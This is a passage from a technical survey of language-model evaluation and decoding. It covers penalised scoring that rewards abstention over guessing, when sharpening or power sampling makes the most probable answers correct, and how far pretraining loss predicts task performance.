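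Post-training can teach a model to abstain, so the pretraining argument can't explain why finished systems still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p > 0$. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The incentive to guess is stronger if the grader sometimes accepts a confident wrong answer.

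Two OpenAI models show how this affects rankings. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, on which the 2026 paper reports:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy but makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined to answer some questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

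This is good evidence that ranking models by accuracy can place the more cautious one lower. It is weaker evidence that grading causes hallucinations, because neither version of the paper compares otherwise identical models trained towards different benchmarks. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers don't always follow the incentive.

### Charging for errors

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the prompt. For a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score of an answer that is right with probability $p$ is then

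$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). An answer held at 60% has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. The same answer is worth giving at a lower threshold:

| Chance of being right | $t = 0$, no penalty | $t = 0.5$, penalty 1 | $t = 0.75$, penalty 3 | $t = 0.9$, penalty 9 |
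|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*Answer or Abstain* (2026) restates the rule as a penalty of 1 for an abstention and $1/(1-t)$ for an error. At $t = 0.75$, one error is therefore penalized as much as four abstentions. Kalai and colleagues mostly use an equivalent version in which an error scores 0 and an abstention scores $t$, because it is easier to explain that abstaining is worth 75% of a correct answer.

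Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, in school exams as well as in machine learning. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt it. No single level of caution suits every penalty, so a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautious to be. Stating it allows one model to adjust its caution and do best under every penalty.

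There are fair objections to such a rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to be careful only when a prompt looks like a penalised exam. Three categories also leave no room for a hedged or partly correct answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out that the rule gives a model an incentive but no information about how likely it is to be right.

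### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In early 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

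In one simple safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also improved the score when the penalty was unstated, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive.

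In another test, larger penalties for errors barely changed how often models abstained, even on the very hard questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models penalties of up to 100 points per error. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 67%, but it still answered most of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made a negligible difference.

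When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, every model's score on those questions improved. GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and rescaled by penalty size, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, but all ten averages remained negative. The models had mostly ignored their stated confidence, which was useful but too high to be a safe basis for answering.

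The two studies used different models, questions and wording, which may explain why only one of them found that models adapt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. Twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule. At $t = 0.75$, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

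Frequent abstention therefore doesn't prove that a model follows the rule. If a model has fixed beliefs and follows the rule, it can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, yet the models did things like this on up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model. Moon also showed the models their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct and asked whether to give that answer. The models still hardly responded to the threshold, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole problem. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond in this test, but changing the threshold barely affected how often they abstained on their own answers.

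Confidence may still affect what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions and related it to their later choice to answer or abstain, allowing for the difficulty of each question. It estimates an "implicit threshold" for each model. This is compatible with Moon's result if a model compares its confidence with its own threshold and is little affected by the one in the prompt. A model's own threshold can be too strict. In a test that Moon summarises, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

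### Putting the threshold outside the model

Since models apply a stated threshold poorly, a separate program can apply it for them. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its reply into a probability, and released only answers whose probability was above $t$. At $t = 0.5$, this method released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the "I abstain" wording, models answered 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were correct. The separate threshold scored higher for all 12 models at $t = 0.5$, but there was no clear difference at $t = 0.75$.

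The conversion has to suit the questions it is used on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method scored below always abstaining at $t = 0.75$. Terven and colleagues met the same difficulty with Qwen3-14B. They trained a second copy of the model to judge whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, using this copy instead of the original model's own judgement raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another dataset, NQ-Open, the method still scored below always abstaining.

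Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself with rewards based on the penalised rule. Their variations on this training gave no consistent gains, even when the penalty in the reward varied with the threshold in the prompt, but each run used only 504 questions. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, when it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds removed most of this inconsistency, though at 0.75 the model still did no better than always abstaining.

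Better reasoning may not solve the problem either. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on long answers that a program could check piece by piece. Reasoning before answering made the answers more accurate but made the models' confidence a worse guide to which pieces were right.

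## When is the most probable answer the correct one?

The probability a model assigns to its own answer can be computed without asking the model how sure it is, and many decoding methods rely on this probability. Lowering the temperature, dropping unlikely tokens and searching for the most probable response all shift the output towards likelier text. These methods don't check whether the answer is correct, so they raise accuracy only if more probable answers are more often correct.

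### Sharpening a distribution

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the sequence probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The power distribution raises every response's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the model's own distribution. A larger $\alpha$ moves probability to the more likely responses, and in the limit $\alpha \to \infty$ the single most likely response has all of it. If every response is one token long, sampling from $p_\alpha$ is the same as sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$.

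Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and three different errors 0.2 each. Sharpening with $\alpha = 2$ squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the correct answer to 0.16/0.28, or 0.57. If the other 0.6 belongs to one shared misconception instead, the correct answer falls to 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. At $\alpha = 4$, the correct answer has a probability of 0.84 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. A single sample without sharpening is right 40% of the time in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether sharpening will help.

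Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, state the general rule. For any score $f(y)$,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f, \ln p\big).$$

As $\alpha$ grows, $\ln p_\alpha(y)$ changes at a rate equal to $\ln p(y)$ minus its average under $p_\alpha$. Responses with above-average log probability therefore gain, and the rest lose. If $f$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, its expected value is the chance of being right, $c$, and the covariance works out as

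$$c(1-c)\,\big(\text{mean } \ln p \text{ of correct responses} - \text{mean } \ln p \text{ of wrong ones}\big).$$

With three scattered errors, the starting rate is $0.24 \times 0.69 = 0.17$. With one shared misconception, it is $0.24 \times (-0.41) = -0.10$.

Sharpening can also raise the probability of the correct answer at first and then lower it as $\alpha$ increases. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.30, one popular error has 0.35, and 35 rare errors have 0.01 each. At $\alpha = 2$ the correct answer rises to 0.42, because the rare errors almost vanish. At $\alpha = 4$ it falls back to 0.35, because the rare errors have almost no probability left to lose and further sharpening mostly shifts probability from the correct answer to the popular error.

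### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Scattered errors can explain how a model outperforms the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games. They trained each model only on games by players below a rating limit. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. The researchers define transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the people who produced its data.

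A model that perfectly predicts the moves of a group of players can't outperform the best of them when sampled at temperature 1, provided each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. The model's move probabilities are the average of the players' own, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Low temperature avoids this limit because it favours the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. Low-temperature sampling beats the best player exactly when greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable move, does.

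The paper gives two situations in which the vote is certain to succeed. In the first, the data come from a single player who usually chooses perfectly but sometimes moves at random. In the second, the data come from several players who each choose perfectly in a different kind of position and at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of those kinds.

Real players fit neither description exactly, but the games show a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that estimate by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at a few critical moments, and that the vote removes many of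 them.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to less varied data, because players' moves in common positions became more uniform as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in positions that recur often, which excludes most of the middle game, and three models are too few to establish the cause. Stronger players may also make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes and more shared ones, which a vote can't remove. The researchers say that their result concerns removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no expert could.

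### Teachers who share a mistake

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from simulated experts, each of whom knew some facts about fictional people and places and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, greedy decoding gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, while accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of the experts. Greedy decoding did better because, for a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

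People often make the same mistake, as with "Sydney" in the Canberra example. Abreu and colleagues accept that a majority vote fails when a misconception is common, but they describe another way for a model to outperform all of its sources, which works if people write more about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each averages 60% across both. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, an ideal predictor is right 78% of the time in both fields, even at temperature 1. The proof about chess players doesn't apply here, because the better-informed writer produces most of the text in each field. In the experiments, models learned most from such specialists when there were many of them and they stuck closely to their own subjects. Models could then reach high accuracy even though no expert knew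 more than about a tenth of the facts.

### The most probable translation is often empty

Sharpening can also produce mistakes that no person made. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the German translation that a neural translation model rated most probable for each of 2,169 English sentences. Checking every possible translation would take far too long. But adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their search could drop any unfinished translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

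The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The most probable translations had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 2.1, compared with 30.3 for ordinary beam search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the likeliest unfinished texts at each step, ten in this case. It did well largely because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also describes the preference for empty output as common, and argues that an imperfect search can hide serious faults in a model.

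The problem was worse for longer sentences, and for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was empty. A good translation needs many tokens, each of which multiplies its probability by a number below one, and the total probability is divided among many good translations. Suppose 50,000 acceptable translations each have a probability of 0.00002, and the empty one has 0.0001. Ordinary sampling produces the empty translation only about once in 10,000 attempts, even though it is five times as likely as any other. Under the power distribution, the probability of the empty translation rises to 1.2% at $\alpha = 4$ and 89% at $\alpha = 8$.

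A perfect predictor would not rate a blank translation as the most probable, assuming that human translators don't leave sentences blank. A larger and better model did so less often, for 25.8% of sentences. Ruling out very short translations didn't solve the problem, because the search then favoured slightly longer ones that were still too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation on a subset of sentences, the most probable translation scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. Length was therefore the main fault in these 2019 systems. GPT-2's most probable continuations were instead bad because they were repetitive.

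### Many names for one answer

The same splitting of probability affects multiple-choice tests. Researchers often score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the listed options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) includes a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't listed. "Puddle" may then score higher than the correct option, even if the model gives most of its probability to some kind of bath.

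Their correction divides each option's probability by how likely it would be without the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{domain prompt})}.$$

The domain prompt is a short neutral text such as "the answer is:". In an invented example, "Puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.0004 after the domain prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. The question makes "Puddle" 10 times as likely and "Whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" scores higher after the correction.

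On the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 of 16 tests. It did not consistently win on three datasets:

- On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the next sentence of a passage, the correction scored 53.5% and average log probability per token scored 77.2%. Many of the wrong endings are odd in themselves, so dividing by their general probability throws away useful evidence.
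- On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers there are stock phrases.
- BoolQ has only "yes" and "no" as answers, and the questions were too hard for most of the models whatever the scoring method.

Holtzman, West and colleagues tested whether competing wordings caused the low scores by reversing the questions in a test of cause and effect. The original question compared "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as reasons why a bar closed. In the reversed version, the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each reason, so synonyms could not compete. The researchers conclude that competition was the main cause, but reversal raised accuracy for only four of eight models compared with plain probability on the original questions. It lowered accuracy for three and left one unchanged. The reversed wording is also less natural,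 which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a limit on how much competition from unlisted texts can matter. If their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options, moving all of it to any one option can't change which option is most probable. Prompts that make a model concentrate probability on the listed options can therefore remove the competition without improving the score.

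### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed the power distribution to improve a base model's reasoning without further training. It differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for what follows.

The difference between low temperature and the power distribution can decide whether sharpening helps. Suppose the correct response begins with "Let" and has a probability of 0.4, while three wrong responses begin with "The" and have a probability of 0.2 each. The first token is then "Let" with probability 0.4 and "The" with probability 0.6. Sampling at temperature 0.5 sharpens these token probabilities, so the model starts correctly only 31% of the time. The power distribution at $\alpha = 2$ sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, so sampling from it gives the correct one 57% of the time. But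 if the three responses that begin with "The" are correct and the other is wrong, low temperature gives a correct response 69% of the time and the power distribution only 43%, so neither method is better in general.

Nobody can sample from the power distribution exactly, because the sum in its denominator covers every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

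1. The model extends the response by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions' probabilities, raised to the power $\alpha$ and corrected for how likely the model was to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if this ratio is at least one, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio.
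4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, HumanEval is the set of programming problems written for Codex, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling |
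|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |

On MATH500, power sampling came close to models trained with reinforcement learning on similar problems. It improved Qwen2.5-Math's score by 25.2 points, but lowering the temperature alone improved it by 19.4. Power sampling still beat low temperature for all three models on all three of these benchmarks, by 1.5 to 14.7 points. Accuracy was highest at $\alpha = 4$ and changed little above $\alpha = 2$.

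These results encouraged the general assumption that, among a base model's continuations of one prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, states this assumption explicitly.

### A wider test

Zenn and Geiping tested this assumption on 14 models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 families, half of them base models and half post-trained. The largest had 8 billion parameters. They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions) and IFEval (whether a response follows the instructions in its prompt).

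They compared eight decoding methods. Four work one token at a time: low temperature, nucleus sampling, top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) and ε-sampling (which drops tokens below a fixed probability). Beam search and a form of best-of-N look for the most probable whole response. This best-of-N keeps the sample with the highest sequence probability, without using the task score. The last two, scalable power sampling and Power-SMC, are faster approximations of the power distribution.

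Whether probability goes with correctness depends on what one compares:

| Comparison | What differs | Were more probable responses more often correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The prompt | Usually, and most strongly on MATH500 |
| Within a method | A setting, such as the number of samples | About as often no as yes |
| Across methods | The decoding method | Not reliably |
| Within a sample | 32 responses to one prompt | On average no link, except on MATH500 |

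Within a dataset, the correlation between a response's probability and its correctness depended mainly on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, and hardly at all on the decoding method. Post-trained models nearly always showed a positive correlation, though on IFEval it was small. Base models varied more, and on IFEval their correlation was consistently negative, meaning that more probable responses were less likely to follow the instructions. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models had been trained on little text of this kind, or couldn't distinguish likely responses that follow the formatting rules from likely ones that break them. The negative correlation fits the definition of plausibility, since a typical continuation on the web need not follow instructions in the text before it.

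Some of these correlations look stronger than they are because the main charts use average values for ten groups of responses, sorted by probability, which hides most of the variation between individual responses. A rank correlation on ungrouped responses showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Using the average log probability per token made little difference to the rank correlation, so response length doesn't explain the pattern.

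A correlation between probability and correctness across prompts doesn't help a model choose between answers to one prompt. Suppose every response to an easy question is probable and right, while every response to a hard question is improbable and wrong. Probability then perfectly predicts which question the model can answer, but sharpening doesn't change its accuracy on either. The covariance identity applies only to comparisons within one prompt, where the correlations were spread evenly around zero. They tended to be more positive for prompts the model usually answered correctly, which makes sense because more of its most likely responses to those prompts are correct.

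Changing a method's settings almost always changed the probability of its output, but accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, with no consistent pattern across models and benchmarks. No alternative reliably beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even though each used its best setting for the benchmark. The power samplers found more probable responses, but these were not always more accurate.

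The 32 responses to each prompt all came from low-temperature sampling, so they were already fairly probable. This leaves less variation, which can weaken a correlation. The result is therefore better evidence against sharpening further than against lowering the temperature from 1.

### Why power sampling's gains vary

This limitation explains part of the conflict with Karan and Du, whose largest gains are over ordinary sampling. The choice of benchmark also explains part of it, because probability and correctness agree best on MATH500. But their gains over low temperature on GPQA and HumanEval remain hard to reconcile with the wider test. The faster samplers probably don't cause the discrepancy, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reports matching or beating the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons. Different models and prompts may explain the rest.

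In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the original power sampling method with its original settings on newer models. On MATH500, it beat sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by 2.35 to 3.5 points. Over eight attempts, however, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 without it, so the method mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the harder AIME competition problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and Qwen3-8B-Base did worse. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

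It is also doubtful that these methods sample from the power distribution at all. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined Power-SMC, which writes many responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 responses, the final set came from only six distinct beginnings. The original method also behaved like a simple search that accepts almost any text more probable than what it has. A simpler rule, which periodically keeps and duplicates the most probable unfinished responses, reproduced most of Power-SMC's gains.

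Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely. This beat low-temperature sampling only when the model was already fairly good at the task. Similarly, Zenn and Geiping found that datasets with higher accuracy also had a stronger link between probability and correctness (a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). They also trained base models on their own high-probability responses, which often helped on MATH500 and gave mixed results elsewhere. Sharpening therefore seems to help most on tasks the model already does well.

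### Counting votes

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, avoids some of these problems. It samples several responses from the model and selects the most common final answer. This combines the votes of different solutions that reach the same answer, whereas sharpening whole responses treats each solution separately.

Choosing the most probable response can be much less accurate than taking a majority vote. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) drew 40 responses per question from Qwen2.5-3B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most probable response was correct 42.8% of the time and the majority vote 90.2%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the figures were 56.3% and 65.2%. The GSM8K gap is so wide that it may have other causes too. For example, the most probable responses may skip the working. But Zenn and Geiping also found that weighting votes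 by probability mostly did worse than counting them equally.

Combining voting with power sampling can undo the advantage. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) took votes over power samples at $\alpha = 4$. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative case, the total probability of correct responses rose, but the probability of the leading wrong answer rose more.

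Sharpening a model's distribution can make a single sample more accurate but make a vote over many samples wrong. In an invented example, three correct solutions with the same answer have a probability of 0.12 each, one wrong solution has 0.22, and 42 other wrong responses have 0.01 each and all give different answers. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.36, so it wins a large vote. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them ($\alpha = 2$) raises that total to 0.45, so a single sample is more often right. But it also raises the wrong solution to 0.51, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

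Yang and colleagues reduce this effect by weighting responses by their rank and limiting how much the top ones can gain.

Choosing among sampled responses can produce the correct answer only if at least one of them contains it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often this happens for three models on 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The majority answer was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was correct 87.7% of the time. When the majority answer was wrong, at least one response was correct only 43% of the time.

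## Does a lower pretraining loss mean better task performance?

Sequence probability can rank responses from one model, but developers mostly use the loss to rank models during pretraining. A large training run costs too much to repeat, so they test designs on small models and extrapolate using scaling laws. These formulas predict the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. Developers also need to know how task scores depend on the loss. Downstream scaling laws are formulas that predict task scores.

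In experiments on ordinary language models, loss is a better guide to task performance than the Canberra example and the proof about copying bits suggest, at least when the models are trained on the same text. In the Canberra example, the model with the highest loss was right most often, but that example is invented. The proof concerns inputs that may be rare.

### Models with equal loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested them on 12 tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and school mathematics. When they plotted scores against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a large one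 that had reached the same loss with less text. On the trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996.

Models with the same loss would not necessarily perform equally well, because an average loss gives little information about rare or unusual prompts. Du and colleagues point out that model size may matter separately on such prompts. They found one apparent exception to the link between loss and performance in published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, where the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss.

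Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for changes that would break the pattern. Using more than 6,000 saved copies of models, they varied the training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the type of network, its size and the optimiser's settings. They measured each model's loss on the text of the correct answers, not how often it chose them, and fitted the curve

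$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on ordinary text, the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that corpus could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted numbers. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and removing duplicate documents from one corpus moved it slightly. Replacing a transformer with a Mamba network hardly moved it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform about equally well on tasks.

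*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) extends this to models trained on the same documents in different ways. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some were trained on each document once, some on the documents many times, and some also on paraphrases written by another model. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tasks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on one curve. It is a little surprising that the paraphrases didn't move the curve, because many of them turned web pages into questions or tables, and changing the training text moved the curve in the earlier study. It may matter that the paraphrases were based only on documents the other models were also trained on.

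### Forecasting the score of a larger model

These studies compare models that already exist. A developer usually wants a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text and proposed that the error rate depends on the loss $L$ as

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

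where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a very poor predictor, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are fitted. Each equal drop in loss multiplies the improvement over $\epsilon$ by the same factor. If $\gamma$ were 1, for instance, lowering the loss by 0.69 nats would double it.

They fitted the formula to small models and used it to forecast the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows how far off the forecasts were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

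| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

The forecasts of the average across tasks were very accurate, but many forecasts for single tasks were too inaccurate to be useful. If a model's true error rate were 30%, a forecast that was off by 80% would miss by 24 percentage points. Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high for some tasks cancel forecasts that are too low for others. Even the forecast of the average could depend heavily on which small models were used in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of them, the forecast error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

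In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed the same data for all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse (inverse scaling), rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

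The figure of 39% probably makes the loss look like a worse predictor of task performance than it is. Gadre and colleagues based their average on only 17 of the 46 tasks, those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. No measure of progress would show a trend on a task that is too hard for every model in the study. Lourie and colleagues report that scores on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions showed no trend in a second collection of models, whose losses were all fairly similar, but did show one across the wider range of losses in Gadre and colleagues' models. Details of the test also matter. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one collection but followed a clean curve in the other, where the models were given a different number of answer choices.

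### A change of ruler

When models are trained on different text, a comparison between them can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, which also contains computer code. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, RedPajama looked like the better training text when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

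As a hypothetical example, suppose two models get the same CoQA score. The one trained on RedPajama has a loss of 3.0 on web text and 1.5 on code, while the one trained on C4 has 2.8 and 2.5. If we compare losses on web text, RedPajama seems to teach the task more efficiently, because the model trained on it gets the same score despite a higher loss. If we compare losses on code, C4 seems more efficient for the same reason. The conclusion changes only because we switched to measuring how well each model predicts code, which has little to do with answering questions about a story.

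### Why the sceptics still use the loss

Two of the three researchers behind the 2025 critique relied on pretraining loss in their next study of scaling. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask where a transformer should have its normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. They compare designs by their pretraining loss, using models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They justify this by assuming a "perplexity-capability correspondence": if two models are trained on the same data and have the same perplexity, they have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities.

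This is consistent with the critique. Suppose a task score stays at chance until the loss reaches 2.2 and then climbs. Nobody who had only seen models with losses above 2.5 could have forecast the climb, but two models that both reach a loss of 2.0 on the same data can still have the same score. Irregular curves make it hard to forecast scores, and the choice of text used to measure loss makes it hard to compare corpora. A researcher comparing two network designs on the same data doesn't need to do either. The 2026 paper limits its method to research on models and says that research on training data probably needs other techniques.

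The assumption alone, however, doesn't show that a design with a lower loss is better and not just different. That conclusion also requires scores to rise as the loss falls, which isn't true of tasks with inverse scaling. The main evidence the paper cites, from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, is about the loss on correct answers, not accuracy.

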